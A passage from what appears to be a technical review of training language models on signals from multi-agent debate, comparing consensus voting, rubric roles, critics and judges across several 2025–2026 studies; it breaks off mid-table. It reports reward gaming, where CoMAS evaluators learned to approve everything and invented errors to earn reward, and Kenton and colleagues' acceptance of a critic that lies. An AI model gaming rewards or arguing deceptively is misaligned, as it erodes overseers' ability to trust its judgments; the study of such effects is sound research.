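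All debaters share one base model in 81.5 per cent of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed, while 27.8 per cent mix models; some studies tried both. A shared model is simpler to run, and it keeps differences in ability from obscuring the effect of the debate. Mixing may help because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, while models from different developers may catch each other's.

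Unequal ability among the debaters is a problem for a training signal. In Carro and colleagues' debates, OpenAI's o3 won more than 70 per cent of its debates against the other three models, even though every model argued both sides of every question. If the winning statements became the preferred half of each preference pair, most of them would be o3's, and the policy would learn to write like o3 whether or not the better answer had won.

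Mixing models produces more stated disagreement. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, September 2026) ran debates on 50 questions about political and social issues. Some groups consisted of copies of one model, and others mixed GPT-5.6 Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and a model called Inkling. After each reply, the debater reported whether it agreed with the argument it was answering. When told to be hostile, debaters in mixed groups reported mild disagreement in 43.7 per cent of replies, compared with 12.0 per cent for copies of one model. Debaters changed their minds about equally rarely in both kinds of group. In two-member debates, they switched answers on 4.8 per cent of turns in mixed pairs and 4.1 per cent in pairs of the same model.

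Different models can also serve as a panel of judges. In *PersonaArena*, Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested how well models play ordinary people in simulated social scenes, such as an anxious 23-year-old dancer deciding whether to cut her hair. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2 each scored the performance on eight qualities, and the final score was normally their average. When the judges disagreed strongly, each submitted its score, reasons and supporting excerpts to a referee, GPT-4o-mini, which set the final score. Shi and colleagues call this a debate, although the judges never reply to one another.

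The panel's overall scores had a correlation of 0.683 with human ratings, compared with 0.669 for Qwen3-32B alone, 0.484 for Mistral and 0.330 for DeepSeek-R1. The panel's lead over Qwen is tiny. By squared correlation, the panel accounts for about 47 per cent of the variation in the human ratings and Qwen for about 45 per cent. Even if 200 scenes had been rated, the 95 per cent interval around 0.683 would run from about 0.60 to 0.75. The human ratings came from only four annotators.

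According to the paper's text, the panel agreed better with humans on all eight qualities, but in the published table Qwen alone was ahead on four, including the richness of the interaction, where it reached 0.768 and the panel 0.631. The clearest advantage of averaging the panel's scores is that it protects a team that doesn't know in advance which judge is best from relying on the wrong one, such as DeepSeek-R1.

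Shi and colleagues used the panel's scores to train Qwen3-8B, first fine-tuning it to imitate the highest-rated scenes and then applying DPO on 665 preference pairs. On RoleBench, a separate test of role-playing, its win rate rose from zero to 28.6 per cent after imitation and 37.1 per cent after DPO, so the scores were good enough to train on. To justify using the whole panel, one would also need to train a model on Qwen3-32B's scores alone and show that it did worse.

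### How many debaters and rounds

Three debaters are common, as in RLDF and in Du and colleagues' arithmetic test. More debaters can add viewpoints, and more rounds let them answer objections, but the amount of text to read grows quickly. If all $n$ debaters reread the whole transcript in each of $r$ rounds, they read $n^2 r(r-1)/2$ statements in total. Three debaters read 9 statements over two rounds and 90 over five, while five debaters read 250 over five rounds.

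On questions of opinion, most of the computation used for debate seems to leave the answers unchanged. Qian found that each debater's first and last answers matched in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of cases, depending on the group. A vote before the debate would usually have produced the same consensus answer. However, after an objection, Qwen3.8-27B often lowered its rating of its own earlier reasoning from complete to partial agreement, even though it kept its answer.

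The instructions did change the tone. Debaters reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 per cent of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5 to 19.3 per cent under hostile ones. Heated disagreement in a transcript may therefore reflect little more than the prompt. Selecting heated debates for training because they look productive would then mean selecting the ones with hostile instructions.

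These questions had no correct answers, and Qian did not measure whether debate improved the answers. Debaters change their minds more usefully when someone can point to a mistake. Du and colleagues' gain on arithmetic required debaters to change their answers. But extra rounds don't reliably help, even on questions with correct answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which Qian cites, found no significant benefit from additional turns. With a fixed budget, one objection and one reply on many questions is a better starting point than five rounds on a few, and a pilot can test whether a third turn changes enough verdicts to be worth adding.

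### What each debater sees

Researchers have settled on defaults for what debaters read without comparing them much. In 72.2 per cent of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed, every debater can read every other debater's arguments, and in 86.1 per cent they read the full text instead of a summary. Full text preserves the details that an objection depends on, but makes the transcript long. Showing each debater the arguments of only a few others is a promising alternative. The survey cites work by Li and others in which this maintained or even improved performance with much less computation. It may also slow the spread of a mistake from one debater to the rest.

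Debaters can write at the same time, seeing only earlier rounds, or take turns. Carro and colleagues compared the two formats and found that taking turns favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker can answer the first speaker's statement from the same round and has the last word. If debaters write at the same time, one can show the judge their statements in both orders and average the verdicts.

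Some debates must take turns, because a critic has to read an answer before criticising it. The bias towards the second speaker does less harm in these debates if the order never changes. When GRPO compares several answers to one question and the critic always goes second, the bias lowers all the rewards by a similar amount, and subtracting the group's average removes most of it. The bias would stay in the reward if some answers in the group had the last word and others did not.

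### Roles without a debate

Several roles can also supply a reward without debating. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Multi-Role Rubric Generation, in which a model writes scoring criteria as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. Each role sees the question and a sample answer, but not the other roles' criteria. It writes three to seven yes-or-no criteria and weights each one 3 for a core need, 2 for a significant issue or 1 for polish. The procedure pools the lists and deletes only exact duplicates, so a concern that several roles express in different words counts several times.

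A judge model then checks a response $y$ to question $x$ against each criterion. With $s_k = 1$ if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, the score is

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. A short rubric might give points for warning about bleeding (3), telling the patient to check with a doctor or pharmacist first (3), suggesting an alternative (2), listing signs of bleeding (2) and using plain language (1). An answer that warns about bleeding, suggests an alternative and uses plain language scores 6 out of 11, or 0.55.

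The score goes straight into GRPO, which here divides the difference from the group's average by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{S(x,y_i) - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four answers earn 3, 6, 6 and 9 of the 11 points, the best has an advantage of about 1.41. The division has a side effect. If three answers earn 10 points and the fourth earns 11 because it alone uses plain language, the fourth has an advantage of about 1.73. Once every answer meets the important criteria, a matter of polish can move the policy as strongly as a missing safety warning did before.

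Fu and colleagues first tested whether the rubrics could identify the best of two or more responses. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, accuracy on the RewardBench-2 test was 74.5 per cent with five roles and 64.4 per cent with one general evaluator that also saw a sample answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 questions from real chatbot users, with GPT-4o writing the rubrics and gpt-oss-120b applying them. The trained model beat the best alternative that used a single evaluator's rubric by 1.7 points on BiGGen Bench, a broad test of open-ended tasks, and by 3.4 points on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations.

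These gains are modest, but they came without any exchange of arguments, so at least some of what people credit to debate may come from asking the same model several different questions. The number of questions also matters. Five roles write up to 35 criteria, so a fair test of the method would compare it with an equally long list from one role. The variety could also come from using different models instead of different roles, and *RubricHub* (2026) combines criteria from several models.

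Debate still appears to help when a speaker may be arguing for something false. Rahman and colleagues also had a single GPT-4o advisor argue for one side, which was the wrong side half the time. Human judges were right in 60.0 per cent of those sessions, compared with 70.1 per cent after a debate. When a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was the judge, debate's advantage was 19 points. These gains came from the opposing speaker, and neither side had an identity persona.

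Roles seem to help set the criteria for judging a response, and arguments seem to help catch mistakes that those criteria miss. A role writes its criteria before it sees the response that the judge will score, so it cannot anticipate every mistake. For example, an answer to the warfarin question might recommend paracetamol "as often as you need". It would meet the criterion for suggesting an alternative, but paracetamol has a maximum daily dose and regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect. A critic that reads the answer can object to that phrase.

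### A specification for medical advice

A design for training on medical questions could therefore use roles to write the criteria and one critic to examine each answer.

| Participant | Task | Sees | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Say what a safe answer must cover on doses and interactions | Question | 3–5 weighted criteria |
| General practitioner | Say what it must ask about symptoms, and when to send the patient to a doctor | Question | 3–5 weighted criteria |
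| Patient on long-term medication | Say what you would need to know to follow the advice at home | Question | 3–5 weighted criteria |
| Generator (the policy) | Answer the patient, with no persona | Question, then the objection | An answer and one reply |
| Critic | Find the error most likely to cause harm, or state that there is none | Question and answer | One objection that quotes the answer |
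| Judge | Check each criterion and decide whether the objection is correct | Everything above | Yes or no for each |

The full prompt for the pharmacist might read:

> You are a community pharmacist. Write three to five yes-or-no criteria that a safe answer to this patient must meet on doses, interactions and reasons not to take a medicine. Weight a criterion 3 if failing it could cause harm, 2 if failing it would leave out something important, and 1 if it concerns polish. Ignore tone and layout.

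The prompt gives the pharmacist no age, nationality or temperament, because none of these should change which drugs interact. The patient's persona should include such details only if they affect the advice, as poor eyesight might by making the small print on a packet hard to read. Deleting a detail and checking whether the criteria change shows whether it belongs.

The generator does not see the criteria, so it can't satisfy them by repeating their wording. The critic doesn't see them either, which leaves it free to find problems that the roles overlooked. The critic is allowed to report no serious error, because a critic that must always object will invent a problem when the answer is sound.

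The reward is the rubric score, capped at perhaps 0.3 if the judge upholds an objection about serious harm. Without the cap, an answer that gives a dangerous dose could still score well by meeting every other criterion. At first, the same model can play the three roles and the critic, with a judge from another developer if the budget allows.

A pilot should run this version alongside two that use less compute, one in which a single role writes the same number of criteria and one without a critic. A real pharmacist should also read a sample of the criteria before training starts, because three roles played by one model can all miss the same drug interaction.

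## Making training signals from what the debaters agree on or correct

The medical design relies on a judge that can tell whether an objection is correct. Training does not need this judge for questions with short final answers, such as mathematics problems, because a program can count the debaters' final answers and treat the consensus as the ground truth. This method requires no answer key, but it works only to the extent that the consensus is correct.

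### Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, call their version Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). Each question goes through five steps:

1. Three copies of a model answer the question separately, each writing out its reasoning (a reasoning trace).
2. Each copy reads the other traces and answers again.
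3. A program extracts the three final answers and takes the most common one as the consensus answer. If all three differ, it picks one at random.
4. The program sorts the final traces into those that reach the consensus answer and those that don't.
5. The model trains to favour traces like the agreeing ones.

Samanta and colleagues compared four training methods for the last step. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate only the traces that agree with the consensus. In GRPO, the policy generates new responses, and each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the stored consensus answer and 0 if not. DPO pairs every agreeing trace with every dissenting one, so a two-to-one split gives two preference pairs and a unanimous debate gives none. KTO, a relative of DPO, uses single traces labelled good or bad instead of pairs, so it can also use unanimous debates.

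They trained four models with two to eight billion parameters, using 1,500 questions from each of three mathematics datasets. The two preference methods usually worked best. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model alone answered 22.9 per cent correctly before training and 46.0 per cent after DPO. When three copies of it debated, their consensus answer was right 32.8 per cent of the time before DPO and 59.7 per cent after. Imitation hardly helped and sometimes did harm. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 57.9 to 42.1 per cent. Microsoft's four-billion-parameter Phi-4B gained nothing on MATH from DPO and 2.8 points from GRPO.

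These gains come partly from the models finishing their answers more often. To save memory, Samanta and colleagues compressed the model weights and cut every response off at 256 tokens, so a model that was still reasoning at that point got no credit. After training, the share of Qwen-2B's responses on GSM8K without a readable answer fell from 13.8 to 0.6 per cent. The same effect is clearer in the tests on other subjects. Qwen-2B's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, rose from 0.5 to 16.8 per cent, which is still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The paper presents this rise as strong generalization, but Llama-3B's rise from 53.0 to 64.6 per cent on CommonsenseQA is more convincing evidence. Samanta and colleagues also report that the improvements persist without the token limit and without compression.

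The quality of the labels is another reason to suspect that the models learned something besides mathematics. Before training, Qwen-2B's three copies reached no agreement on 45.6 per cent of GSM8K questions, so nearly half of the "consensus" answers were random picks. Training on these labels still almost doubled the model's accuracy, which is easier to explain if the model mainly learned to reach an answer in time than if it learned which answers are right. The labels were much better for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model. With GRPO, consensus labels led to debate accuracies of 44.8 per cent on MATH and 84.2 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 48.6 and 83.2 per cent for labels from the answer key.

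To test whether the debate itself matters, Samanta and colleagues also trained on a majority vote over the copies' first answers, given before any copy had read another's. They did this with GRPO, as in the TTRL method, and with DPO, as in ScPO. The table gives the change in a single model's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test and model | GRPO on a vote | DPO on a vote | DPO on a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
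| MATH, Qwen-2B | +18.0 | +2.3 | +16.7 |
| MATH, Llama-3B | +5.3 | +3.4 | +12.5 |
| MATH, Phi-4B | +6.1 | +0.1 | +6.9 |
| MATH, Llama-8B | +7.5 | +3.7 | +17.1 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-2B | +24.5 | +15.9 | +23.8 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3B | −22.3 | +1.6 | +3.7 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4B | +4.8 | +5.9 | +7.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama-8B | −13.5 | +12.9 | +18.2 |

Debate beats a vote in all eight rows when both use DPO, which is the fairer comparison. Some of the advantage comes from the other copies' traces, which the debate version adds to the training prompt, rather than from better labels. On GSM8K, adding those traces raised a single model's first answers by only 0.9 to 1.9 points, so most of the lead must have another source. That source may be the larger number of responses, since three copies write six over two rounds. A vote among six independent answers would be the right control for this. The figures are less stable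 than their small margins of error suggest. DPO on debates raises Phi-4B's MATH score by 6.9 points in this comparison but not at all in the main results.

### Debate, Train, Evolve

MACA stores the results of its debates and then trains on them. *Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) puts debate and training in a loop. The policy debates with other models or copies of itself, trains on the consensus answers, and replaces its earlier version in the next set of debates. The loop stops when accuracy on held-out questions no longer improves, or after five cycles.

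A debate ends as soon as all answers match, which may happen before any debater has argued. Otherwise each debater must say why its own answer might be wrong, name a flaw in the reasoning of two others, and change its answer only if it can add a new step of reasoning. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, these instructions reduced the rate at which debaters copied a wrong answer without giving a new reason, from 0.28 to 0.13. The debate lasts at most five rounds, and a majority vote decides the answer if the debaters still disagree.

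The policy then writes new responses, and GRPO trains it on the reward

$$r = 2\,[y = y^*] + 0.5\,\text{isFmt}(y) + 0.5\,e^{-|y|/120}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the response's answer $y$ matches the consensus answer $y^*$ and 0 if it doesn't. The function isFmt checks that the response puts its reasoning and its answer between the required tags. The last term rewards brevity, where $|y|$ is the length in tokens. A correctly formatted response of 120 tokens earns 2.68 if it agrees with the consensus and 0.68 if it disagrees. No response that disagrees can reach 1, and every response that agrees gets more than 2, so format and brevity only decide between responses on the same side. (The appendix lists a somewhat different set of rewards, including one for giving a number, so it is not certain that this exact formula produced the results.)

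The table shows accuracy before and after one cycle, with the debate among three untrained models for comparison.

| Model | GSM-Plus, before | GSM-Plus, three debaters | GSM-Plus, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 53.3 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.8 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 84.1 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6 | 74.2 | 74.7 | 90.7 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.8 | 77.3 | 78.9 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
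| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 | 72.6 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6 | 60.8 | 66.2 | 81.7 | 86.8 |

On GSM-Plus, every trained model did slightly better alone than three untrained models did in debate, using a fraction of the compute per question. The smallest model gained the most, but the 14-billion Qwen gained more than the 7-billion one. The 7-billion model also lost 2.4 points on GSM8K, which Srivastava and colleagues attribute to shortcuts in its traces that hurt it on easier questions. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B scores 81.7 per cent on GSM8K here, while MACA's eight-billion Llama reached 77.4 per cent after training. The set-ups differ in many ways, but this comparison gives an idea of how much a 256-token limit can depress a starting score.

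Training on GSM8K also raised scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by 2.5 points on average. The apparent transfer from GSM-Plus to GSM8K is less trustworthy. Training used 10,552 GSM-Plus questions, exactly eight times the 1,319 in GSM8K's test set, which suggests that they are rewritten GSM8K test questions.

Nearly all the benefit came from the first cycle. In the second, the larger models mostly lost between 0.4 and 1.4 points, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on GSM-Plus. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. It depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced the KL divergence between successive versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.37 to 0.19, with much less forgetting.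 For models of up to three billion parameters, the researchers therefore lowered the temperature from 0.7 in the first cycle to 0.3 in later ones.

The best training method differed between the two projects. MACA did best with DPO or KTO, while in *Debate, Train, Evolve* GRPO brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 55.9 per cent on GSM-Plus, compared with 51.3 for DPO and 47.3 for imitation. This is possibly because GRPO in *Debate, Train, Evolve* directly rewarded format and brevity, whereas MACA's preference pairs may have taught the same habits indirectly under its token limit. Imitation did worst in both projects.

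### A wrong majority among five debaters

Suppose five debaters have to work out the original price of a jacket that costs $80 after a 20 per cent discount. The right answer is $100. Two debaters get $100, but the other three add 20 per cent to $80 and get $96, which becomes the consensus answer.

MACA with DPO pairs each of the three wrong traces with each of the two right ones, and all six preference pairs rank the wrong trace higher. Training on them makes the mistaken step (taking 20 per cent of the sale price) more likely and the correct division by 0.8 less likely.

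GRPO has the same effect even if the policy usually gets the question right. Suppose the policy writes four new responses, three answering $100 and one answering $96. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.25. Each correct $100 response gets an advantage of −0.25, and the incorrect $96 response gets +0.75. Under the reward in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, a rambling and badly formatted response still earns more than 2 for answering $96.

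How often the majority is wrong depends on how accurate the debaters are on the question. With two plausible answers and five independent debaters, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time if each debater is right 60 per cent of the time, but only 32 per cent if each is right 40 per cent of the time. Training on agreement therefore tends to strengthen whichever answer the model already favours. This raises overall accuracy if the model favours the right answer on most questions, but makes the model worse on the rest. Debaters that abandon a right answer to join the majority make wrong labels even more common.

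Keeping only questions on which at least four of the five debaters agree raises the share of right labels from 68 to 79 per cent when debaters are right 60 per cent of the time, but lowers it from 32 to 21 per cent when they are right 40 per cent of the time. In both cases, the filter discards 58 per cent of the questions. It therefore helps on questions within the model's ability and hurts on questions beyond it. Similarly, MACA's gain of up to 27.6 points in self-consistency, meaning how often repeated answers to a question match, would not by itself show that the answers had improved, because a model that always answers $96 is perfectly consistent. In their tests, however, Samanta and colleagues found that gains in consistency and accuracy were closely correlated, with correlations above 0.86.

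### Whether debate adds anything to a vote

If agreement is the signal, the debaters may not need to talk to each other. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared nine debate set-ups with a majority vote over five initial answers on seven tests. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1 per cent alone, 73.8 with the best debate set-up and 76.9 with the vote. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4. They concluded that most of the gain credited to debate comes from having several answers to choose from.

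The averages somewhat overstate the vote's advantage with Qwen, because its lead comes from two tests with numerical answers. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99.0 per cent and the best debate set-up 84.0, and on GSM8K the vote led by 3.7 points. On each of the other five tests, at least one debate set-up beat the vote, though choosing the best of nine after seeing the results favours debate. With Llama, the vote won on five of the seven tests.

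Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. In their model, a debater's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The debater answers by drawing a ball at random. It then looks at the other debaters' answers (and its own) and adds one ball of the matching colour for each. If $\alpha^{(k)}$ is the number of balls for answer $k$, $c^{(k)}$ the number of debaters who gave that answer, and answer 1 is correct, the belief in the correct answer becomes

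$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{\alpha^{(1)} + c^{(1)}}{\sum_k \big(\alpha^{(k)} + c^{(k)}\big)}$$

If five debaters each start with three balls for $100 and two for $96, on average three of them will say $100, and the new share for $100 is 6 out of 10, the same 60 per cent as before. A lucky round in which all five say $100 raises the share to 80 per cent, and a round in which only one does lowers it to 40 per cent. These changes cancel out on average, which makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. Talking changes individual debaters' beliefs but doesn't make the debaters more accurate on average.

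The result depends on the assumption that debaters only count answers. In the urn model, "$96, because 20 per cent of 80 is 16" and "$100, because 80 is four fifths of the price" count equally, and no debater checks either. Since arguments have no effect, debate unsurprisingly adds nothing. The result is still a useful baseline, because a model that can't tell a good argument from a bad one will behave much like the urn model.

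Several replies relax this assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) lets debaters weight answers by stated confidence, and proves that belief in the right answer then tends to rise if confident debaters are right more often. It also proposes more varied first answers, which improve the starting odds but don't change the martingale. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds balls to the urn for the debater's own assessment of the arguments. If training makes that assessment favour the truth, accuracy increases from round to round. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the urn result alongside a theorem by Hu and others, which shows that debate can beat the initial vote when the debaters' answers carry information about an underlying concept. The two theorems don't conflict, because they make different assumptions about what a debater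 learns from the others.

The assumption that fits better seems to vary with the model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B gained little over a vote, as the urn model predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B kept gaining across rounds. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that debate always lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA compared with a vote on the first answers. Yet in Choi and colleagues' results for the same test, all nine debate set-ups scored higher than the vote with Qwen and lower with Llama.

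These studies measure only answers, but the text of a debate can also improve a training signal. A debate may reach the same answer as a vote while also producing reasoning traces that have survived an objection. MACA's comparison is the most direct evidence that training on such traces helps, subject to the reservations above. *Debate, Train, Evolve* includes no model trained on a plain vote, and one of its results suggests the opposite. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 51.6 per cent on GSM-Plus when trained only on questions the debaters had argued about, and 55.9 per cent when the data also included questions on which they had agreed at once. The larger size of the full set may explain the difference, but the questions that needed no debate were clearly useful.

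Some systems instead use known answers to train the skill of debating, and these are easy to confuse with the methods discussed here. SDRL, the method in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trains a model to make better use of other debaters' arguments. MAPoRL trains several models together to correct and persuade one another, with rewards from a separate reward model, and MADA-RL belongs to the same family. In all of them, debate is the task the policy is trained to do, and the reward comes from outside the debate. These systems may well produce better debaters for MACA or a similar method, but their results are not evidence that a debate can replace an answer key.

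### Preference pairs from corrections

Unlike a vote, a correction shows which argument led from a wrong answer to a right one. *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (Zhou, Huang and Liao, 2025) uses that argument to build preference pairs. A small student model, Mistral-7B, debates with three stronger teachers (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for up to four rounds. After each round, a program compares the answers with an answer key. Debaters that were wrong write down what they think went wrong, those that were right explain the errors to them, and all the debaters use these notes to answer again.

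Each pair comes from a small tree. The root is the prompt that all debaters received in one round, including the previous answers, reflections and feedback, and the two branches are a right and a wrong response to it. For the jacket, the root might contain the answer $96 and a teacher's remark that the shop took 20 per cent off the original price. One response then divides 80 by 0.8 to get $100, and the other repeats $96. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss with this longer prompt. The student learns to prefer $100 given the objection, whereas the majority of three would have taught it to prefer $96, but this works only because the branches were labelled right or wrong using an answer key.

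The student first imitates correct responses and then trains on the pairs. Its average score on MATH and three subjects from a broad knowledge test rose from 24.0 to 36.0 per cent after imitation, and to 38.2 after training on the pairs. So 12 of the 14 points came from imitating text that stronger models helped to produce. The best result from a single teacher without debate was 35.2. On MATH, training on the pairs slightly lowered Mistral's score, from 17.6 to 17.3 per cent, but raised that of the stronger Llama-3.1-8B from 47.1 to 48.0.

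The pairs have a clearer effect on the student's ability to fix mistakes. On physics questions, the trained student scored 34.8 per cent at first and 36.9 per cent after a prompt to reflect on its answer. A student trained without reflections and feedback scored 31.4 per cent after the same prompt. This suggests that the first student learned something about correcting answers as well as the answers themselves.

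Online multi-agent preference learning runs the discussion during training, so the corrections come from the current policy instead of a stored debate. Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, train two copies of a model that reads images and text. Both look at a pair of responses to a question about an image, and a human label, hidden from them, marks the better one. The Critic, as the paper calls it, examines the pair and chooses a response. The Generator reads that critique, makes its own choice and gives feedback, and the Critic chooses again. (This Critic compares two responses and does not have to argue against either.)

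The rewards depend on whether the discussion helped:

| Critic's first choice | Critic's revised choice | Reward for the revision | Reward for the Generator's choice, if right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Each pair of responses appears in both orders, and a model earns a further point for a judgment only if it chooses the better response both times. In the third row, where the Critic abandons a right choice after reading the Generator's feedback, a Generator that was right loses as much as one that was wrong. This penalty is meant to discourage confusing feedback, but it also falls on a Generator whose sound explanation the Critic misread.

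If the Generator and the revised Critic both choose correctly, the Generator tries to improve the preferred response. The Critic compares the two versions without knowing which is new, and its choice becomes the reward for the rewrite. Pairs that fail this test go into a queue for another attempt, and between 21 and 35 per cent of these retries succeed.

Training on 39,369 pairs raised the Generator's average score on eight tests of its responses by 2.4 points at two and four billion parameters, and by 3.5 points at eight billion. It scored higher than all the compared methods at the two larger sizes, but lower than GRPO and DPO with ordinary preference labels at two billion. Using one model for both roles reduced the gain at four billion from 2.4 to 0.4 points, which is unusually direct evidence for training the roles separately.

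The discussion didn't work as intended. During training of the four-billion-parameter model, the Critic's revised choices were less accurate than its first ones, so feedback introduced more errors than it corrected. The Generator may have benefited mostly from practice in comparing responses, and little from the discussion. Having both models judge the pair without reading each other's responses would test this.

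### Scores from the other debaters

Human labels and answer keys are often unavailable, and many questions have no short answer to vote on. *CoMAS* (Co-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems), by Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), lets the models in training reward one another. For each question, a solver proposes a solution, a critic looks for mistakes in it, and a judge scores the solution after reading the criticism. The procedure fills each role by drawing at random from the models in training, so every model learns all three roles, and the same model may fill two of them.

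The score $s$ is 3 if the solution is right and the criticism fails, 2 if the criticism finds minor flaws, and 1 if it finds a fatal one. The rewards are

$$r_{\text{solution}} = \frac{s-1}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{criticism}} = \frac{3-s}{2}$$

The solver's and evaluator's rewards always add up to 1, so each gains only at the other's expense. The scorer has no stake in either side because it gets nothing for its verdict, though it loses a point if the program can't read the verdict.

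Xue and colleagues used CoMAS to train four copies of Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 questions in mathematics, coding and science. Answering alone, the trained model gained between 1.0 and 4.4 points on each of seven tests, averaged over five runs, and its overall average rose from 54.2 to 56.2 per cent. A model trained on majority votes instead averaged 55.5 per cent, although only 600 of the 2,000 questions gave it a real training signal. Voting was impossible on the coding and science questions, so it received dummy rewards for those.

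The largest reported gain, 19.8 points on GSM8K, came when several trained models worked together in a conversation framework called AutoGen. The untrained model scored 84.0 per cent alone but only 52.6 per cent in AutoGen. Training raised the AutoGen score to 72.4 per cent, which recovered only part of the accuracy lost by using the framework.

Removing parts of the procedure shows why the rewards are adversarial. When Xue and colleagues dropped the scoring step and let the evaluators approve or reject solutions directly, with a reward for agreeing with one another, the average reward climbed towards its maximum of 1 because the models had learned to approve everything. When they dropped the criticism instead, the scorers became steadily stricter. Both versions ended up less accurate on average than the untrained model.

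Four models also did better than one, but they generated 16 times as much text during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding models. A mixed pair of one Qwen and one Llama model gained 2.2 points when answering alone, compared with 0.3 for two Qwen models. In AutoGen, however, the Qwen pair did better on most tests, contrary to the paper's claim that the mixed pair was consistently better.

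The rewards are a surprisingly weak guide to whether a solution is correct. Late in training, 50.1 per cent of the solutions they marked as correct were correct. The model's accuracy on the validation questions was 45.8 per cent at that point, so marking solutions at random would have done almost as well. The share of correct solutions that the rewards marked as correct fell from 38.1 to 29.0 per cent over the last two thirds of training.

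A printed example shows how a correct score can still reinforce mistakes. The problem is to find the length of a copper wire from its mass, density and diameter. The solution gets the radius wrong by a factor of ten and arrives at 49 centimetres instead of about 50 metres. The evaluator identifies the wrong radius, but it also lists two errors that don't exist and repeats 49 centimetres as the correct length. The scorer gives a 1, citing an incorrect value of pi that the solution did not use. The solver rightly gets no reward, but the evaluator gets the full reward for its whole criticism, including the invented errors.

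## Rewarding an answer with a judge's verdict after a critic has argued against it

In CoMAS, the models that scored the solutions were also being trained, and their scores were a poor guide to correctness. Kenton and colleagues, in a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, keep the judge fixed. A model writes a solution, the same model in a second role argues against it, and the judge's verdict sets the reward for both roles. The problems are mathematical and have known answers, which the researchers don't use for training but only to measure how far the verdicts depart from the truth as training goes on.

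The policy is a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, and half of them are reserved for validation. The judge model solved 66.7 per cent of the validation problems on its own. The policy starts slightly below that level and soon exceeds it. The pairing imitates how Kenton and colleagues expect developers to work, with one generation of models supervising the training of the next.

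A debate has two turns. In the first, the generator reasons in private, then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer. In the second, the critic reads the question and the visible solution, reasons in private, and writes an objection within a word limit. The judge then reads all the visible text and decides whether the final answer is correct. In the comparison runs with single-judge feedback, the judge sees only the question and the solution. Another run uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to estimate how well the policy could do with perfect feedback.

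Only the generator's first answer is used after training, so the critic's honesty matters less than its effect on that answer. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case as hard as possible regardless of the facts. They even accept a critic that lies, provided the pressure improves the first answer.

### From eight votes to an advantage

The judge reads each debate eight times independently. The generator's reward $r$ is the share of the eight verdicts that accept its answer, and the critic gets $1-r$. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

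Eight votes give a finer signal than one, but the signal is still noisy. If the judge accepts an answer three times out of four on average, the standard error of its eight-vote reward is about 0.15, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.625 means little on its own. There are also a few penalties. For example, a response without the required private reasoning section gets a total reward of −1, regardless of the votes.

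The reinforcement learning algorithm is proprietary, so this illustration of the next step uses a method in the style of GRPO. Suppose the policy writes four solutions to one problem, each solution gets its own critique, and the judge accepts the solutions 8, 6, 3 and 3 times, respectively.

| Solution | Votes in favour | Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
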